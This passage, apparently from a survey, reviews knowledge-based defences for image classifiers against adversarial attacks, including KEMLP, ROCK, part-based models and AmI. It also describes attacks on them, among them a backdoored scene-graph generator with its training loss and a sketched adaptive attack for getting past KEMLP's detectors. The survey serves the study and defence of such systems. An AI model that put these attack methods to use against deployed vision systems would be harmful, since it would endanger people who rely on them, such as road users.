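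Mumuni and Mumuni are more optimistic about using knowledge of which objects occur together. They consider it a potent defence in many real situations, because attackers would find it hard to meet the requirements for evading it. That may be true of an attacker with a printed sticker and no access to the model. But the adaptive attack by Yin and colleagues on the context checker is hard to reconcile with this view, because it usually produced both a wrong label and normal-looking surroundings. Nobody seems to have published a similar attack on LogicDef, so its accuracy against an informed attacker is unknown.

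### Attacks on the scene graph

A false object label can also distort the relations that might expose it, because scene-graph generators use object labels to predict relations. In *Neural Motifs*, Zellers, Yatskar and colleagues (2017) found that labels strongly predict relations in Visual Genome. For two related objects, guessing the most common relation between objects with those labels was right 70% of the time, and the right relation was among the five most common 97% of the time. Guessing the most common relation did better than the best generators of the time. The generator they then built adjusts its relation predictions separately for each pair of labels.

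Suppose such a generator receives the false label "cat" for the patched train. Cats often stand near doors but never have them, so the generator may change "has door" to "near door", and the rule about trains no longer applies. The false label would then have made the graph more consistent before it reached the reasoning layer.

Attackers can also target the relations directly. Chang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Backdoor Attacks in Scene Graph Generation via Global Context Pathway*, describe security research on these generators as limited. They cite one test-time attack, in which the attacker chooses a set of relations and alters the picture to steer the generator towards them. In their own attack, the attacker distributes a generator with a backdoor that is triggered by a patch somewhere in the picture. In their example, the trigger makes the generator report that objects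 are "in front of" a car, whatever their real relation to it. The attack is meant to leave the names and positions of the objects unchanged.

A generator ranks all the relations in a picture by confidence, so the false one has to rank highly. The attacker therefore adds a term to the training loss:

$$\max(0,\; m-z^{+}+z^{-})$$

Here $z^{+}$ is the average score of the false relation, "in front of", for pairs that involve a car, $z^{-}$ is the average score of the 20 strongest predictions for other pairs, and $m$ is a margin. The loss is zero only when $z^{+}$ exceeds $z^{-}$ by at least $m$. A second term penalizes the generator for predicting the false relation when there is no trigger.

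One open-vocabulary generator, which can also predict relations absent from its training data, ranked the false relation among its 100 most confident predictions for 59.0% of the targeted pairs, compared with none of them on unaltered pictures. The share of real relations it found fell only from 19.1% to 18.8%, so a buyer who tested it on ordinary photographs would probably not notice the attack. A check on which labels occur together would not detect it either, because the labels are still correct.

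The low recall is a problem even without an attacker, because a rule cannot use a relation that the generator has missed. The unattacked generator's 100 best guesses included fewer than one in five of the annotated relations.

Chang and colleagues traced the backdoor's effect to the part of the generator that summarises the whole picture. When they replaced this summary with one from the same picture without the trigger, the attack's success fell by 100% in that family of generators and by 97% in another design. A real defender has no trigger-free copy of the picture, so could not use this replacement to stop the attack. Designers had added the summary to give the generator more context, but it also let a patch far from the car change the car's relations.

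### Later work on rules and scene graphs

Much of the later work addresses accidental errors. HiKER-SGG connects the scene graph to a graph of everyday knowledge, drawn from sources such as ConceptNet, and passes information between the two. It first chooses a broad category, such as "animal", and then a narrower one within it. Zhang and colleagues tested it on 20 kinds of corruption, including smoke, sun glare and water drops, and it outperformed other scene graph generators without training on corrupted pictures. Unlike adversarial attacks, however, these corruptions are not designed to exploit a system's weakest point. If an attacker changed the first decision from "animal" to "vehicle", the system would no longer consider "cat".

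Other systems remove implausible relations after the generator has finished. *Enhancing Scene Graph Generation with Hierarchical Relationships and Commonsense Knowledge* (2023) describes one that asks a language model whether relations make sense. A small open model did about as well as a larger commercial one, but it took 3.4 seconds per picture on a single graphics card, which is far too slow for a moving car. The system accepts the generator's ten most confident relations and checks only the next 20. Skipping the top ten saves time, but confidence is often a poor guide to accuracy under attack, and an attacker could avoid the check by making a false relation one of those ten.

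*Visual Commonsense Driven Knowledge Refinements for Scene Graph Generation* (2026) returns to explicit rules. Its program mines constraints from annotated pictures, including which spatial arrangements are possible and how many objects can fill a role. A logic solver removes predictions that break the constraints, fills in missing relations, and gives a readable reason for each correction. A final step keeps only the knowledge that improves results. This could be a drawback for security, because a rule that ordinary pictures never break would not improve results on them but might expose an attack.

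CADAR is a closer successor to LogicDef in purpose. *A Neurosymbolic Framework for Interpretable Cognitive Attack Detection in Augmented Reality* (Chen, Andreyev and colleagues, 2025) introduced it for augmented reality, in which a headset or phone adds virtual objects to the user's view. CADAR detects additions meant to mislead the user, such as "FREE PARKING" laid over a "NO PARKING" sign. A vision-language model turns each video frame into a graph of objects and relations, and scores each object for how important and how reasonable it is in the scene. The system then tracks the objects from frame to frame and raises an alarm if an object's description or appearance changes more than expected from its history, if an important object disappears for two frames, or if a new object scores low for reasonableness. CADAR classified 80.1% of cases correctly, compared with 69.4% for the next best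 method.

Most of these checks depend on change over time, and only the one for new objects relies mainly on common sense about the scene. The system adds each accepted observation to the object's history, so an attacker might evade the checks by changing a sign gradually. The attacks in the test were also designed to deceive the person wearing the headset. An attack on the vision-language model itself could corrupt the graph before any checks began.

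## Extra detectors tied to the main network by logical rules

LogicDef can use only the relations that a scene-graph generator finds. When a task has only a few classes, a designer can instead decide in advance what evidence matters and train a detector for each piece of it. *Knowledge Enhanced Machine Learning Pipeline against Diverse Adversarial Attacks* (Gürel, Qi and colleagues, 2021) does this for road signs. Its system, KEMLP, keeps an ordinary classifier as the main network and adds auxiliary models that detect features such as an octagonal border. Rules such as "a stop sign is octagonal" connect these features to the sign's class. Such rules have almost no exceptions, so road signs are an easier test than everyday common sense would be.

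### How the rules correct the main network

KEMLP has two kinds of rule. In a permissive rule, the auxiliary finding implies the class, as in "if the sign is octagonal, it is a stop sign." In a preventative rule, the class implies the finding, as in "if it is a stop sign, it is octagonal." Both of these rules hold because stop signs are octagonal and no other sign is. A 50 speed limit sign has a round red border, but so do several other signs, so only the preventative rule holds for the border. A permissive rule for that sign has to use the digits.

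A factor graph combines the models' outputs. For the question of whether a picture shows a stop sign, let $o$ be 1 for yes and 0 for no. The main network's output is $s_*$, and the auxiliary outputs are $s_i$ for permissive rules and $s_j$ for preventative ones, all either 0 or 1. Then

$$P(o\mid s)\ \propto\ \exp\Big(b_o+w_*\mathbb{1}\{o=s_*\}+\sum_i w_i\mathbb{1}\{s_i\Rightarrow o\}+\sum_j w_j\mathbb{1}\{o\Rightarrow s_j\}\Big)$$

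where $\mathbb{1}\{\cdot\}$ is 1 if the statement inside is true and 0 otherwise, each $w$ is a learned weight, and $b_o$ is a constant for each answer.

Suppose an attacker makes the main network mislabel a stop sign, but the auxiliary detectors still find the octagonal border and the word STOP. With the constants at zero and the weights below, each answer's score is the sum of the weights of the factors that agree with it.

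| Factor | Weight | "Stop sign" | "Not a stop sign" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main network's output is "not a stop sign" | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| If the border is octagonal, it is a stop sign | 1.5 | 1.5 | 0 |
| If it has the word STOP, it is a stop sign | 1.5 | 1.5 | 0 |
| If it is a stop sign, the border is octagonal | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Total | | 6 | 5 |

The last rule applies only to stop signs, so the label "not a stop sign" cannot violate it. The probability of a stop sign is $e^6/(e^6+e^5)$, or 73%, so the auxiliaries override the main network. The preventative rule matters in the opposite case, when the main network labels a speed-limit sign as a stop sign. With no octagon and no STOP, the totals are 5 for a stop sign and 6 against, so the probability of a stop sign is 27%.

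The margin is small in both cases. If the perturbation on the stop sign also hides the word STOP from its detector, the probability of a stop sign drops to 38% and the system makes the same mistake as its main network.

Gürel and colleagues trained each auxiliary detector to suit its rule. Under a permissive rule, detecting an octagon that isn't there does the most damage, so they penalized the octagon detector more heavily for mistakes on signs that aren't octagonal. They reversed this weighting for a preventative rule, where missing a real octagon does the most damage.

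The weights were harder to learn because the main network is almost perfect on ordinary pictures. Ordinary training therefore gives it nearly all the weight, and the rules never change the answer. To correct this, the researchers randomly flipped the main network's output in a share of the training examples, which prepares the system for attacks that fool the main network but don't target the auxiliary detectors.

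### What the theorem requires

Gürel and colleagues also prove that, under certain conditions, KEMLP is more accurate than its main network. They measure weighted robust accuracy, the average of clean and robust accuracy weighted by how common clean and attacked pictures are. The theorem covers yes-or-no questions with $n$ permissive and $n$ preventative auxiliaries. KEMLP is better if

$$1-\exp\Big(-\frac{(n+1)\,\gamma^2}{4}\Big)\;>\;A_{\text{main}}$$

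for clean and for attacked pictures, where $A_{\text{main}}$ is the main network's weighted robust accuracy. The quantity $\gamma$ measures how good the models are on average:

$$\gamma=\frac{\alpha_*-\tfrac12+\min(G_1,\,G_0)}{n+1},\qquad G_1=\sum_i\alpha_i-\sum_j\epsilon_j,\qquad G_0=\sum_j\alpha_j-\sum_i\epsilon_i$$

Here $\alpha_*$ is the main network's accuracy, $i$ runs over the permissive auxiliaries and $j$ over the preventative ones. Clean and attacked pictures have separate rates, and so separate values of $\gamma$. For a permissive octagon detector, the truth rate $\alpha$ is how often it finds an octagon on stop signs, and the false rate $\epsilon$ is how often it finds one on other signs. For a preventative detector, $\alpha$ is how often it finds no octagon on other signs, and $\epsilon$ is how often it finds none on stop signs. $G_1$ is therefore the auxiliaries' net contribution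 on stop signs, $G_0$ is their net contribution on other signs, and the formula uses the smaller of the two.

If every auxiliary has a truth rate of 75% and a false rate of 25%, $\gamma$ is about 0.5. If the main network's weighted accuracy is also 0.9, the condition becomes $(n+1)\times0.0625>\ln 10\approx2.303$, so $n+1$ must exceed 36.8. The theorem therefore guarantees an improvement only with at least 36 auxiliaries of each kind, or 72 in all.

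That is far more than independent detectors would need, because the bound is loose. The proof gives the main network and each auxiliary an equal vote. With five auxiliaries of each kind, each right 75% of the time, the vote would be right 92% of the time even if the main network were always wrong.

The road-sign system has one permissive and one preventative rule for each sign. With $n=1$, even flawless models give a $\gamma$ of only 0.75. The left side of the condition is then 0.245, so the theorem could guarantee an improvement only over a main network with a weighted accuracy below about 25%. The main networks in the sticker tests below had weighted accuracies between 45% and 92.5%, so the evidence for the system comes from the experiments, not the theorem.

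### When detectors fail together

The proof assumes that the models err independently, given the true class and whether the picture is clean or attacked. But an attacker can make several models fail at once, as the earlier count of five detectors showed. KEMLP's auxiliary networks are vulnerable to this because they all depend on GrabCut, a conventional program that first separates the sign from its background. The system then passes only the border pixels to the border detectors, and an outline of the symbol or digits to the content detectors. If a perturbation spoils GrabCut's mask, every auxiliary network receives a bad input.

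Suppose an attack spoils the mask on 15% of pictures and fools the main network on all of them. As the designer adds detectors, the theorem's bound approaches 100%, but accuracy under this attack could hardly exceed 85%.

Seventeen of the 18 auxiliaries also have the same architecture as the main network and learn from the same signs, which makes the networks more likely to fail together. Their inputs differ from the main network's, which should reduce transfer, but a perturbation that redraws part of the border can affect both. Gürel and colleagues show attacked signs from which GrabCut and the edge filter still extract a clean border and symbol, but those perturbations targeted the main network. An attacker who wanted to spoil the mask would have made different ones.

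### Results on road signs

The experiments used 12 of the 43 types of sign in GTSRB, a German road-sign dataset, and 3,888 test pictures of 32 by 32 pixels. Gürel and colleagues built KEMLP around seven versions of the main network: an undefended one, four with adversarial training at different budgets, and two with occlusion training, which prepares a network for small adversarial rectangles placed over the sign.

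The physical attack used stickers that other researchers had designed against the same kind of network. The stickers were added digitally to 40 pictures of stop signs.

| Main network | Stickers, alone | Stickers, with KEMLP | Clean, alone | Clean, with KEMLP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended | 5% | 87.5% | 100% | 100% |
| Adversarial training, 8/255 | 37.5% | 90% | 97.5% | 100% |
| Occlusion training, 5 by 5 pixels | 90% | 100% | 95% | 100% |
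| Occlusion training, 7 by 7 pixels | 32.5% | 100% | 57.5% | 100% |

The improvement on the undefended network is large, but the better occlusion-trained network did slightly better without any rules (90% against 87.5%, a difference of one sign out of 40).

For norm-bounded attacks, the researchers ran 1,000 steps of PGD. Their white-box attack used the main network's gradients. They also ran two black-box attacks, one using a substitute for the main network and one using a single network trained to imitate the whole system's answers.

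| Attack | Undefended, alone | Undefended, with KEMLP | Adversarially trained (8/255), alone | Adversarially trained, with KEMLP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 99.38% | 98.28% | 93.72% | 96.79% |
| White-box, 8/255 | 43.13% | 71.76% | 71.76% | 81.58% |
| White-box, 32/255 | 3.63% | 26.13% | 13.01% | 30.61% |
| Black-box, copy of main network, 8/255 | 67.98% | 79.53% | 89.02% | 90.23% |
| Black-box, copy of whole system, 8/255 | 60.52% | 76.18% | 87.11% | 89.40% |

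Adding the auxiliaries to the undefended network gave the same white-box accuracy at 8/255 as adversarial training alone, with better clean accuracy. Under black-box attacks at 8/255, KEMLP added only one or two points to the accuracy of the network adversarially trained at 8/255, but 4.5 to 9.4 points to that of the networks trained at 16/255 and 32/255. At 32/255, KEMLP lowered the accuracy of the network trained at 32/255 from 66.08% to 65.23% under the black-box attack on a copy of the whole system.

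The "unforeseen" attacks use gradients to optimise other distortions that no network had trained on, such as fog, snow, compression errors and elastic warping. Under white-box attack, KEMLP raised the undefended network's accuracy by 17 to 36 points, for example from 27.01% to 63.40% under the stronger compression attack. In the black-box test with a copy of the whole system, the gains were 8 to 16 points.

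Natural corruptions allow a fairer comparison, because nobody optimises them against the main network. Only three of 15 types reduced the undefended network's accuracy by more than 10 points. KEMLP raised accuracy from 57.61% to 72.43% under altered contrast and from 85.52% to 89.58% under altered brightness, but only from 76.23% to 78.14% in fog.

The clean results also do not depend on the strength of an attack. Adversarial training at 16/255 had reduced clean accuracy to 84.54%, and KEMLP raised it to 94.68%. A knowledge-based method should offer this kind of recovery, though a second classifier with ordinary training might have provided much of it.

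The tables somewhat overstate KEMLP's robustness. Gürel and colleagues tried 11 values for the share of flipped training examples and report the best for each table: 0.8 for white-box attacks, 0.2 for black-box attacks and corruptions, and 0.4 for stickers. A defender could not choose the best value this way without knowing which attack was coming. However, they still report consistent gains over the main networks across 46 attacks and corruptions when the share is fixed at 0.5.

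### What the white-box attacker could target

The white-box attacker had access only to the main network and received no gradients from the auxiliary networks, GrabCut, the edge filter or the factor graph. Gürel and colleagues explain that the usual end-to-end attack is impossible because some components are not differentiable. The comparison therefore favors KEMLP, because the attack targets the whole undefended system but only one of KEMLP's 19 models.

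The attack still degraded the auxiliary models. At 32/255, the accuracy of KEMLP around the undefended network fell from 98.28% to 26.13%, although the attack had not targeted 18 of its models. Some of this drop probably comes from damage to the image itself, since a change of 32 steps per colour value can blur a border in such a small image.

The researchers argue that the robustness does not come only from gradient masking, in which a defence hides useful gradients without removing adversarial examples, because the black-box tests show a similar trend. The tests support this up to a point, but the copy of the whole system is one ordinary network trained to reproduce KEMLP's outputs. It has no separate mask or border detectors, so its gradients give the attacker little guidance on how to fool the ones in KEMLP.

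An adaptive attacker could mount a stronger attack with a method like the one described earlier for rounded pixels. They would compute GrabCut's mask, hold it fixed while calculating gradients, and recompute it after each step. The edge filter would need a smooth approximation. The attacker could then add the losses of the main network and the few auxiliary detectors that matter for the target sign. To pass a stop sign off as a 50 speed limit sign, these would be mainly the detectors for octagons, round red borders and digits. Accuracy under such an attack could fall anywhere between the figures in the table and zero.

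### How much of the gain comes from the rules

KEMLP has 19 models and the networks in the comparison have one, so some of its advantage may come from numbers alone. Gürel and colleagues compared it with adversarial and occlusion training but not with an ensemble of the same models without rules. Their results therefore cannot show how many points the rules added. The formula gives some indication. For a yes-or-no question, the log-odds of "stop sign" are

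$$b+w_*(2s_*-1)+\sum_i w_i s_i-\sum_j w_j(1-s_j)$$

This is a weighted sum of the models' outputs plus a constant $b$, which is logistic regression. A preventative term, $-w_j(1-s_j)$, equals $w_js_j-w_j$, and training can absorb the $-w_j$ into $b$, so permissive and preventative outputs enter the sum in the same way. The direction of a rule still matters for training the auxiliary, and the rules determine which auxiliaries count for which sign. But a small network trained on all 19 outputs could probably learn those connections from the pictures.

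The choice of signs narrows the difference further. Six of the 12 signs have a border that no other sign in the set shares. On these pictures, "is the border octagonal?" and "is this a stop sign?" have the same answers, so the octagon detector is a second stop-sign classifier that uses only the border. The same holds for 15 of the 17 yes-or-no auxiliaries. The theorem's guarantee for a majority vote would also hold for an ensemble of stop-sign classifiers with the same truth and false rates.

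KEMLP differs from a plain ensemble mostly in that its members use different inputs. Knowledge of road signs guided the choice of inputs by suggesting that borders and symbols identify a sign while the background does not. Philippon and Gagné used no rules and got some benefit from a related kind of diversity, in which members learned different groupings of the classes. On this evidence, most of KEMLP's gain probably comes from its varied inputs, and an ensemble given the same borders and outlines would keep much of it. Rules should matter more when several classes share each feature, because then no single detector can identify the sign.

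### Later road-sign systems

University of Surrey researchers and colleagues learned the rules from examples instead of writing them. *Explainable and Trustworthy Traffic Sign Detection for Safe Autonomous Driving* (2023) uses inductive logic programming, which searches for logical rules that fit positive examples and exclude negative ones. It reports that rules about colour and shape were 100% accurate on images from two published attacks, on which a neural classifier did poorly. Those attacks were designed to fool neural networks, so an attacker might still be able to alter the colours and shapes that the rules use. A related system by Chaghazardi, Fallah and Tamaddoni-Nezhad (2023) splits sign detection into one sub-task per feature.

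Chaghazardi, Fallah and Tamaddoni-Nezhad (2024), in *Trustworthy Vision for Autonomous Vehicles*, moved the learned rules into training. One network predicts a sign's class, shape and colour, and each of 11 signs has a rule. For example, a no-passing sign is round and red. The training penalty is 1 minus the truth of the best-satisfied rule. If the network gives "no passing" a probability of 0.8, "circle" 0.7 and "red" 0.9, the version that uses the lowest of these probabilities gives the rule a truth of 0.7 and a penalty of 0.3. The penalty does not depend on whether the best-satisfied rule is the right one, so the network still has to learn which rule is right from the ordinary labels.

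Their comparison comes closer than KEMLP's to isolating the effect of the rules, because the baseline also predicts all three labels but has no rule penalty. The version with rules was only slightly better on normal stop signs but clearly better on stop signs from five attack datasets, which included stickers, dirt and shadows. The test used just 50 pictures of each sign, and the attack images already existed, so none were designed to fool the new network.

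Sarvestani, Schmidt and Roohi (2026), in *NeuroShield*, trained on all 43 signs and combined rules with adversarial training. Their network computes one list of 512 features for each picture, and small output layers use this list to predict the class and attributes such as shape, colour and type of symbol. This is the opposite of KEMLP's separate detectors, since a perturbation that corrupts the shared features can change every output at once. The hope is that training will make those features more robust. The main rule penalty is

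$$-\log\min\Big(\frac{\prod_j p_j^{w_j}}{p_{\text{class}}},\,1\Big)$$

where $p_{\text{class}}$ is the probability of the class, $p_j$ is the probability of each attribute that the class should have, and $w_j$ is the attribute's weight. (The paper adds a tiny constant to avoid dividing by zero.) If the class has a probability of 0.9 and its three attributes 0.8, 0.9 and 0.5, their product is 0.36 with equal weights of 1. The ratio is 0.4 and the penalty about 0.92. An earlier version that checked each attribute separately had little effect on robustness. The final version also raises the weights of whichever attributes the network currently predicts worst.

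At 8/255, the versions with rules scored 18.1 points higher than adversarial training alone when training used the fast gradient sign method, and 17.35 points higher when it used PGD, with no loss of clean accuracy. Sarvestani and colleagues tested them with the same two attacks. These can use gradients from the whole network, so the test is more direct than KEMLP's, though weaker than AutoAttack. The baseline may also have been weak, because adversarial training alone added only about 10 points, compared with nearly 29 at the same budget in the experiments by Gürel and colleagues. Those experiments used only 12 signs and a different network, but a gap that large suggests longer or better adversarial training might have reduced the rules' advantage.

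*NeuroShield* has a second penalty that treats signs with the same attributes as equivalent. For a 30 limit, the target splits the probability equally among all the speed limits, so with eight signs each gets 12.5%. This makes mistakes easier to interpret, because the network is more likely to confuse a speed limit with another speed limit than with a stop sign. But the penalty also encourages uncertainty between 30 and 80, and only the ordinary classification loss counteracts this.

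## Recognising an object from its parts and attributes

KEMLP used a main network to name the sign directly and other detectors to correct its answer. A stricter design drops the main network and works out an object's name only from its detected parts, such as a head and wings, or attributes, such as red and round. An attacker can then change the name only by changing which parts or attributes the system detects. The protection depends on how hard these detections are to change and how many errors in them the final step can tolerate.

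### How ROCK names an object

*Recognizing Object by Components with Human Prior Knowledge Enhances Adversarial Robustness* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2022) introduces a system of this kind called ROCK. ROCK is based on recognition-by-components, a psychological theory that people recognise an object by dividing it into its main parts and noting how they fit together. Its common-sense knowledge consists of facts about which parts touch, for example that a bird's torso joins its head and legs.

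A segmentation network divides the picture into a 28 by 28 grid. For each cell, it gives a probability for the background and for every part of every kind of object. Bird heads and cat heads count as different parts.

ROCK then draws a separate map for each kind of object. On the bird map, for example, a cell is background if the background is at least as probable as all the bird parts combined. Otherwise, the cell takes the label of the most probable bird part. ROCK keeps only the largest connected patch of each part, because segmentation networks often produce stray cells.

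The last step applies the rules. Each rule names two parts that should touch, and it matches if ROCK has found both and their patches are connected. The score for object $c$ is

$$S_c=\frac{\sum_r N_r\,m_r\,P_r}{\sum_r N_r}$$

where $m_r$ is 1 if rule $r$ matches and 0 if it does not, and $P_r$ adds up the part probabilities over the cells of the two patches. $N_r$ is how often the two parts touch in the training pictures, so a link that is often hidden counts for less. The object with the highest score gives the answer.

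Suppose a picture of a bird has 40 torso cells, 10 head cells and 20 wing cells, each with a probability of 0.9, and the legs are hidden. The head-torso rule has half the total weight, the wing-torso rule 30% and the leg-torso rule 20%. The bird's score is $0.5\times45+0.3\times54=38.7$. An attack turns the ten head cells into a cat's head. The bird loses its head-torso link but still scores 16.2 from the wing-torso rule. The cat scores zero because it has a head but no torso. To get the answer "cat", the attacker also has to turn the torso into a cat's torso that touches the head.

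The rules are less useful for telling similar objects apart. The larger of ROCK's two main tests has 125 categories, but Li, Wang and colleagues wrote the rules for only eight broad groups. All fish share the same three rules, which link the body to the head, fins and tail. These rules cannot distinguish one kind of fish from another, so the segmentation network has to do so by telling their heads and fins apart.

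### ROCK under attack

The test for whether two patches touch has a yes-or-no answer, so it gives an attacker no gradient. Li, Wang and colleagues designed five adaptive attacks to get around this. Four attack the segmentation by pushing cells away from their true parts, towards the parts in another picture, towards the background, or towards random parts. The fifth removes the touching test and attacks the rest of the score, including the rule weights. They report the lowest accuracy from any of the five, and also ran AutoAttack with gradients from the strongest one.

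The table gives robust accuracy under AutoAttack. The comparison networks learned only to label whole objects, and the first has nearly the same layers as ROCK. The adversarial training uses a strong variant of TRADES, which penalises a network when its predictions differ between the clean and altered versions of a picture.

| Training and budget | Network | 10 categories | 125 categories |
|---|---|---|---|
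| Ordinary, 1/255 | Whole-object, same layers | 3.9% | 4.8% |
| Ordinary, 1/255 | ROCK | 23.3% | 9.2% |
| Adversarial, 8/255 | Whole-object, same layers | 25.1% | 9.7% |
| Adversarial, 8/255 | Whole-object, larger network | 28.8% | 14.2% |
| Adversarial, 8/255 | ROCK | 31.7% | 17.3% |
| Adversarial, 8/255 | ROCK, larger network | 33.1% | 20.4% |

Without adversarial training, ROCK offers little protection against attack. With perturbations limited to 2/255, a quarter of the usual limit for small pictures, its accuracy on the ten categories was 5.7%. With adversarial training, it beat a whole-object network of similar size by about seven percentage points on both tests, and its accuracy on unaltered pictures was slightly higher.

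The choice of attack made a larger difference than that. The adversarially trained ROCK on ten categories had 42.7% accuracy under PGD at 8/255 when the attack targeted random parts, but 32.6% when it followed the score. The researchers had used the random-parts attack in training, which may explain some of the difference. An attack that also used a smooth approximation of the touching test might lower the accuracy further.

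Attacks without access to gradients looked much weaker. An attack that estimates the gradient from 5,120 queries left an ordinarily trained ROCK 52.3% accurate on the ten categories with perturbations of up to 8/255. White-box attacks had cut the same system's accuracy to 28.2% with perturbations of up to 1/255. The comparison networks were only about 10% accurate under the query attack, so ROCK does seem harder to attack without its weights. But the 52.3% figure is a poor guide to its accuracy against an attacker who has them.

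### Part labels and part knowledge

ROCK differs from an ordinary classifier in two ways that are easy to confuse. Its training data mark where each part is, which is far more information than one name per picture, and it applies rules about how the parts connect. Li, Wang and colleagues separated the two by removing components and attacking what was left with 40 steps of PGD:

| System | 10 categories, clean | 10 categories, 1/255 | 125 categories, clean | 125 categories, 0.5/255 |
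|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole-object network, same layers | 80.0% | 5.4% | 66.3% | 23.1% |
| Segments objects, without parts | 82.2% | 14.4% | 66.0% | 24.9% |
| Segments parts, without rules | 84.8% | 19.4% | 69.8% | 27.9% |
| Full ROCK | 80.7% | 28.2% | 66.7% | 31.3% |

On both tests, the rules account for about two-fifths of the total gain in robust accuracy, and the richer labels for the rest. The rules also lower clean accuracy by three or four points, perhaps because the segmentation network was not trained to satisfy them.

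The rules may account for less than two-fifths of the gain. Removing them also removes the step that blocks gradients, which makes the version without rules easier to attack. Some of the gain credited to the rules could therefore come from a weaker attack on the full version. Four years later, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), members of the same laboratory, similarly warned in *PartImageNet++ Dataset* that the non-differentiable step in ROCK could have led to an overestimate of its robustness.

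Another of ROCK's experiments suggests that the rules do not have to be common sense. A program divided objects into parts without human labels. The parts had no names, so nobody could write rules such as "heads join torsos". Instead, the system adopted a rule whenever two parts touched in 90% of a category's training pictures. This version kept most of ROCK's robustness. On 45 categories chosen because the program's parts looked reasonable, it was 19.6% accurate under attack at 1/255, compared with 22.6% for ROCK with human part labels and at most 8.0% for the whole-object networks. Its accuracy on clean images was eight points lower than that of ROCK with human labels.

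In *Part-Based Models Improve Adversarial Robustness*, Sitawarin, Pongmala and colleagues (2022) also begin with a part segmentation network, but they use a tiny neural network instead of rules to name the object from the segmentation alone. In one version, this second network receives five numbers for each part: a confidence score, the two coordinates of the part's centre, and its spread in each direction. It can learn from these that heads tend to lie near bodies. Training minimises a weighted sum of the errors in naming the object and in marking its parts.

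The whole model is differentiable, so AutoAttack can follow gradients from the label back to the pixels. This makes the robust accuracies more trustworthy than ROCK's. Each cell below gives clean accuracy and then robust accuracy at 8/255. The baseline is ResNet-50, a standard classifier of about the same size.

| Training | Model | Part-ImageNet | Cityscapes | PASCAL-Part |
|---|---|---|---|---|
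| PGD | ResNet-50 | 74.7% / 37.7% | 79.5% / 68.4% | 47.1% / 37.8% |
| PGD | Part model | 86.5% / 39.2% | 94.2% / 69.9% | 52.2% / 38.5% |
| TRADES | ResNet-50 | 90.6% / 7.7% | 96.7% / 52.5% | 80.2% / 12.6% |
| TRADES | Part model | 90.8% / 24.1% | 97.1% / 63.0% | 88.5% / 29.5% |

In the first two rows, robust accuracy rises by less than two points, but clean accuracy rises by 5 to 15 points. In the last two rows, where the researchers chose settings that kept clean accuracy high, robust accuracy rises by 10 to 17 points. The part model thus recovers some of the clean accuracy that models usually lose in adversarial training.

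However, the tasks were easy. Part-ImageNet was reduced to 11 broad groups, Cityscapes to people versus vehicles, and PASCAL-Part to five classes. The baseline's 47.1% clean accuracy on five classes also suggests that it had too little data to learn well, which is when extra labels of any kind help most.

Sitawarin and colleagues attribute the gain to the richer labels, which they think lead the network to learn more robust features. Their pictures of attacked segmentations partly support this. Successful attacks changed the part labels of most of the object's cells but left the outlines of the parts and of the object mostly intact. This helps a model that uses shape more than it helps a rule about which parts touch, because if an attack relabels a bird's head and body as a turtle's, the two still touch.

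Labelling parts takes a lot of work, which kept both systems to small datasets. Li, Liu and colleagues addressed this by marking the parts in 100 pictures for each of ImageNet's 1,000 categories. The work took 50 people about 8,000 hours. For many objects they took the list of parts from Wikidata, a public knowledge base, which divides a hammer into a handle, a striker and a hammerhead. Where Wikidata had no clear list, they asked volunteers. Some objects, such as flatworms, had no obvious parts, so they counted the whole object as one part.

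The laboratory that built ROCK then trained a classifier that learns to mark parts as a side task, and used a segmentation network to label the parts in the remaining pictures. The new system keeps the part labels from ROCK but has no linkage rules. The side task adds no computation when the finished classifier names an object. The laboratory reports better robustness on ImageNet than strong adversarially trained baselines.

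### An early warning from face recognition

Parts can also be used to check an existing network's predictions. Sitawarin and colleagues mention a detector by Freitas and colleagues (2020) that finds an object's parts and raises an alarm if they do not fit the predicted label. Nobody had tested it with an adaptive attack when Sitawarin and colleagues wrote.

Attacks Meet Interpretability (AmI), an attack detector for face recognition that Tao and colleagues presented in 2018, received more scrutiny. Its premise is that a correct identification should depend on features people understand, such as the eyes, nose and mouth. According to *Enhancing Adversarial Example Detection Through Model Explanation* (2025), AmI first identifies the neurons in a face-recognition network that respond to these features. It then makes a copy of the network in which those neurons have a stronger effect and the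 others a weaker one. If the original and the copy identify different people, AmI rejects the picture as an attack.

*Is AmI (Attacks Meet Interpretability) Robust to Adversarial Examples?* (Carlini, 2019) has a one-word abstract, "No". Carlini found that even attacks designed without knowledge of AmI could reduce its detection rate to 0% when the attacker would accept any wrong identification. The two copies of the network have the same underlying weights, so one perturbation could, unsurprisingly, give both the same wrong answer.

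*Attacks Meet Interpretability (AmI) Evaluation and Findings* (2023) is less dismissive. It reports that AmI is very sensitive to its settings and that, with different settings, it still works against Carlini's attack. It also criticises both earlier evaluations as incomplete, noting that Carlini measured only missed attacks. But a defence that works only with certain settings needs to be tested with a new adaptive attack for each setting, because otherwise only the defender gets to adjust to the other side's method.

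### Attributes that change to fit the wrong label

AmI was built on the assumption that human-readable features would still indicate the right answer during an attack. Gulshad, Akata and colleagues (2019), in *Understanding Misclassifications by Attributes*, examined what happens to such features. They attacked an ordinary classifier, then used its internal features to predict attributes such as the colour of a bird's head. On a clean picture of a painted bunting, the predicted attributes included a red belly and a blue head. After an attack that made the classifier answer "herring gull", the predicted attributes included a white belly and a white head.

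The attack did not target the predicted attributes, but they changed because the attribute predictor used features from the attacked network. Checking the prediction against a rule that gulls have white heads would not have revealed the error. When an adversarially trained network still classified the image correctly, the predicted attributes matched the true class.

Identifying birds from their attributes helped somewhat against attack. At an attack budget of 0.01 (about 2.5/255), the ordinary classifier's accuracy on 200 bird species fell from 81% to 31%, while a classifier that used the predicted attributes lost only about 20 points from a clean accuracy of 76.9%. Gulshad and colleagues suggest that similar species share many attributes, so an attack has to change many of them to change the predicted species. On 50 kinds of animal, which have less in common, both classifiers lost about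 20 points. Neither result shows how well the attribute classifier would withstand an attack aimed at it.

Concept bottleneck models first predict such attributes, called concepts, and then classify the object from those concepts alone. The second step is simple, often linear, so a person can see which concepts led to an answer. *Understanding and Improving Adversarial Robustness of Neural Probabilistic Circuits* (Chen and Zhao, 2025) cites two earlier studies of these models under attack. Rasheed and colleagues found them more robust than ordinary networks to attacks on the class, whereas Sinha and colleagues found that they often gave wrong answers when the attack targeted the concepts.

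A linear predictor can make this second attack easy. If "red" has a weight of 6 for one sign and every other concept has a weight of 1 or 2, an attacker who changes only the colour removes most of the evidence for that sign.

### Neural probabilistic circuits

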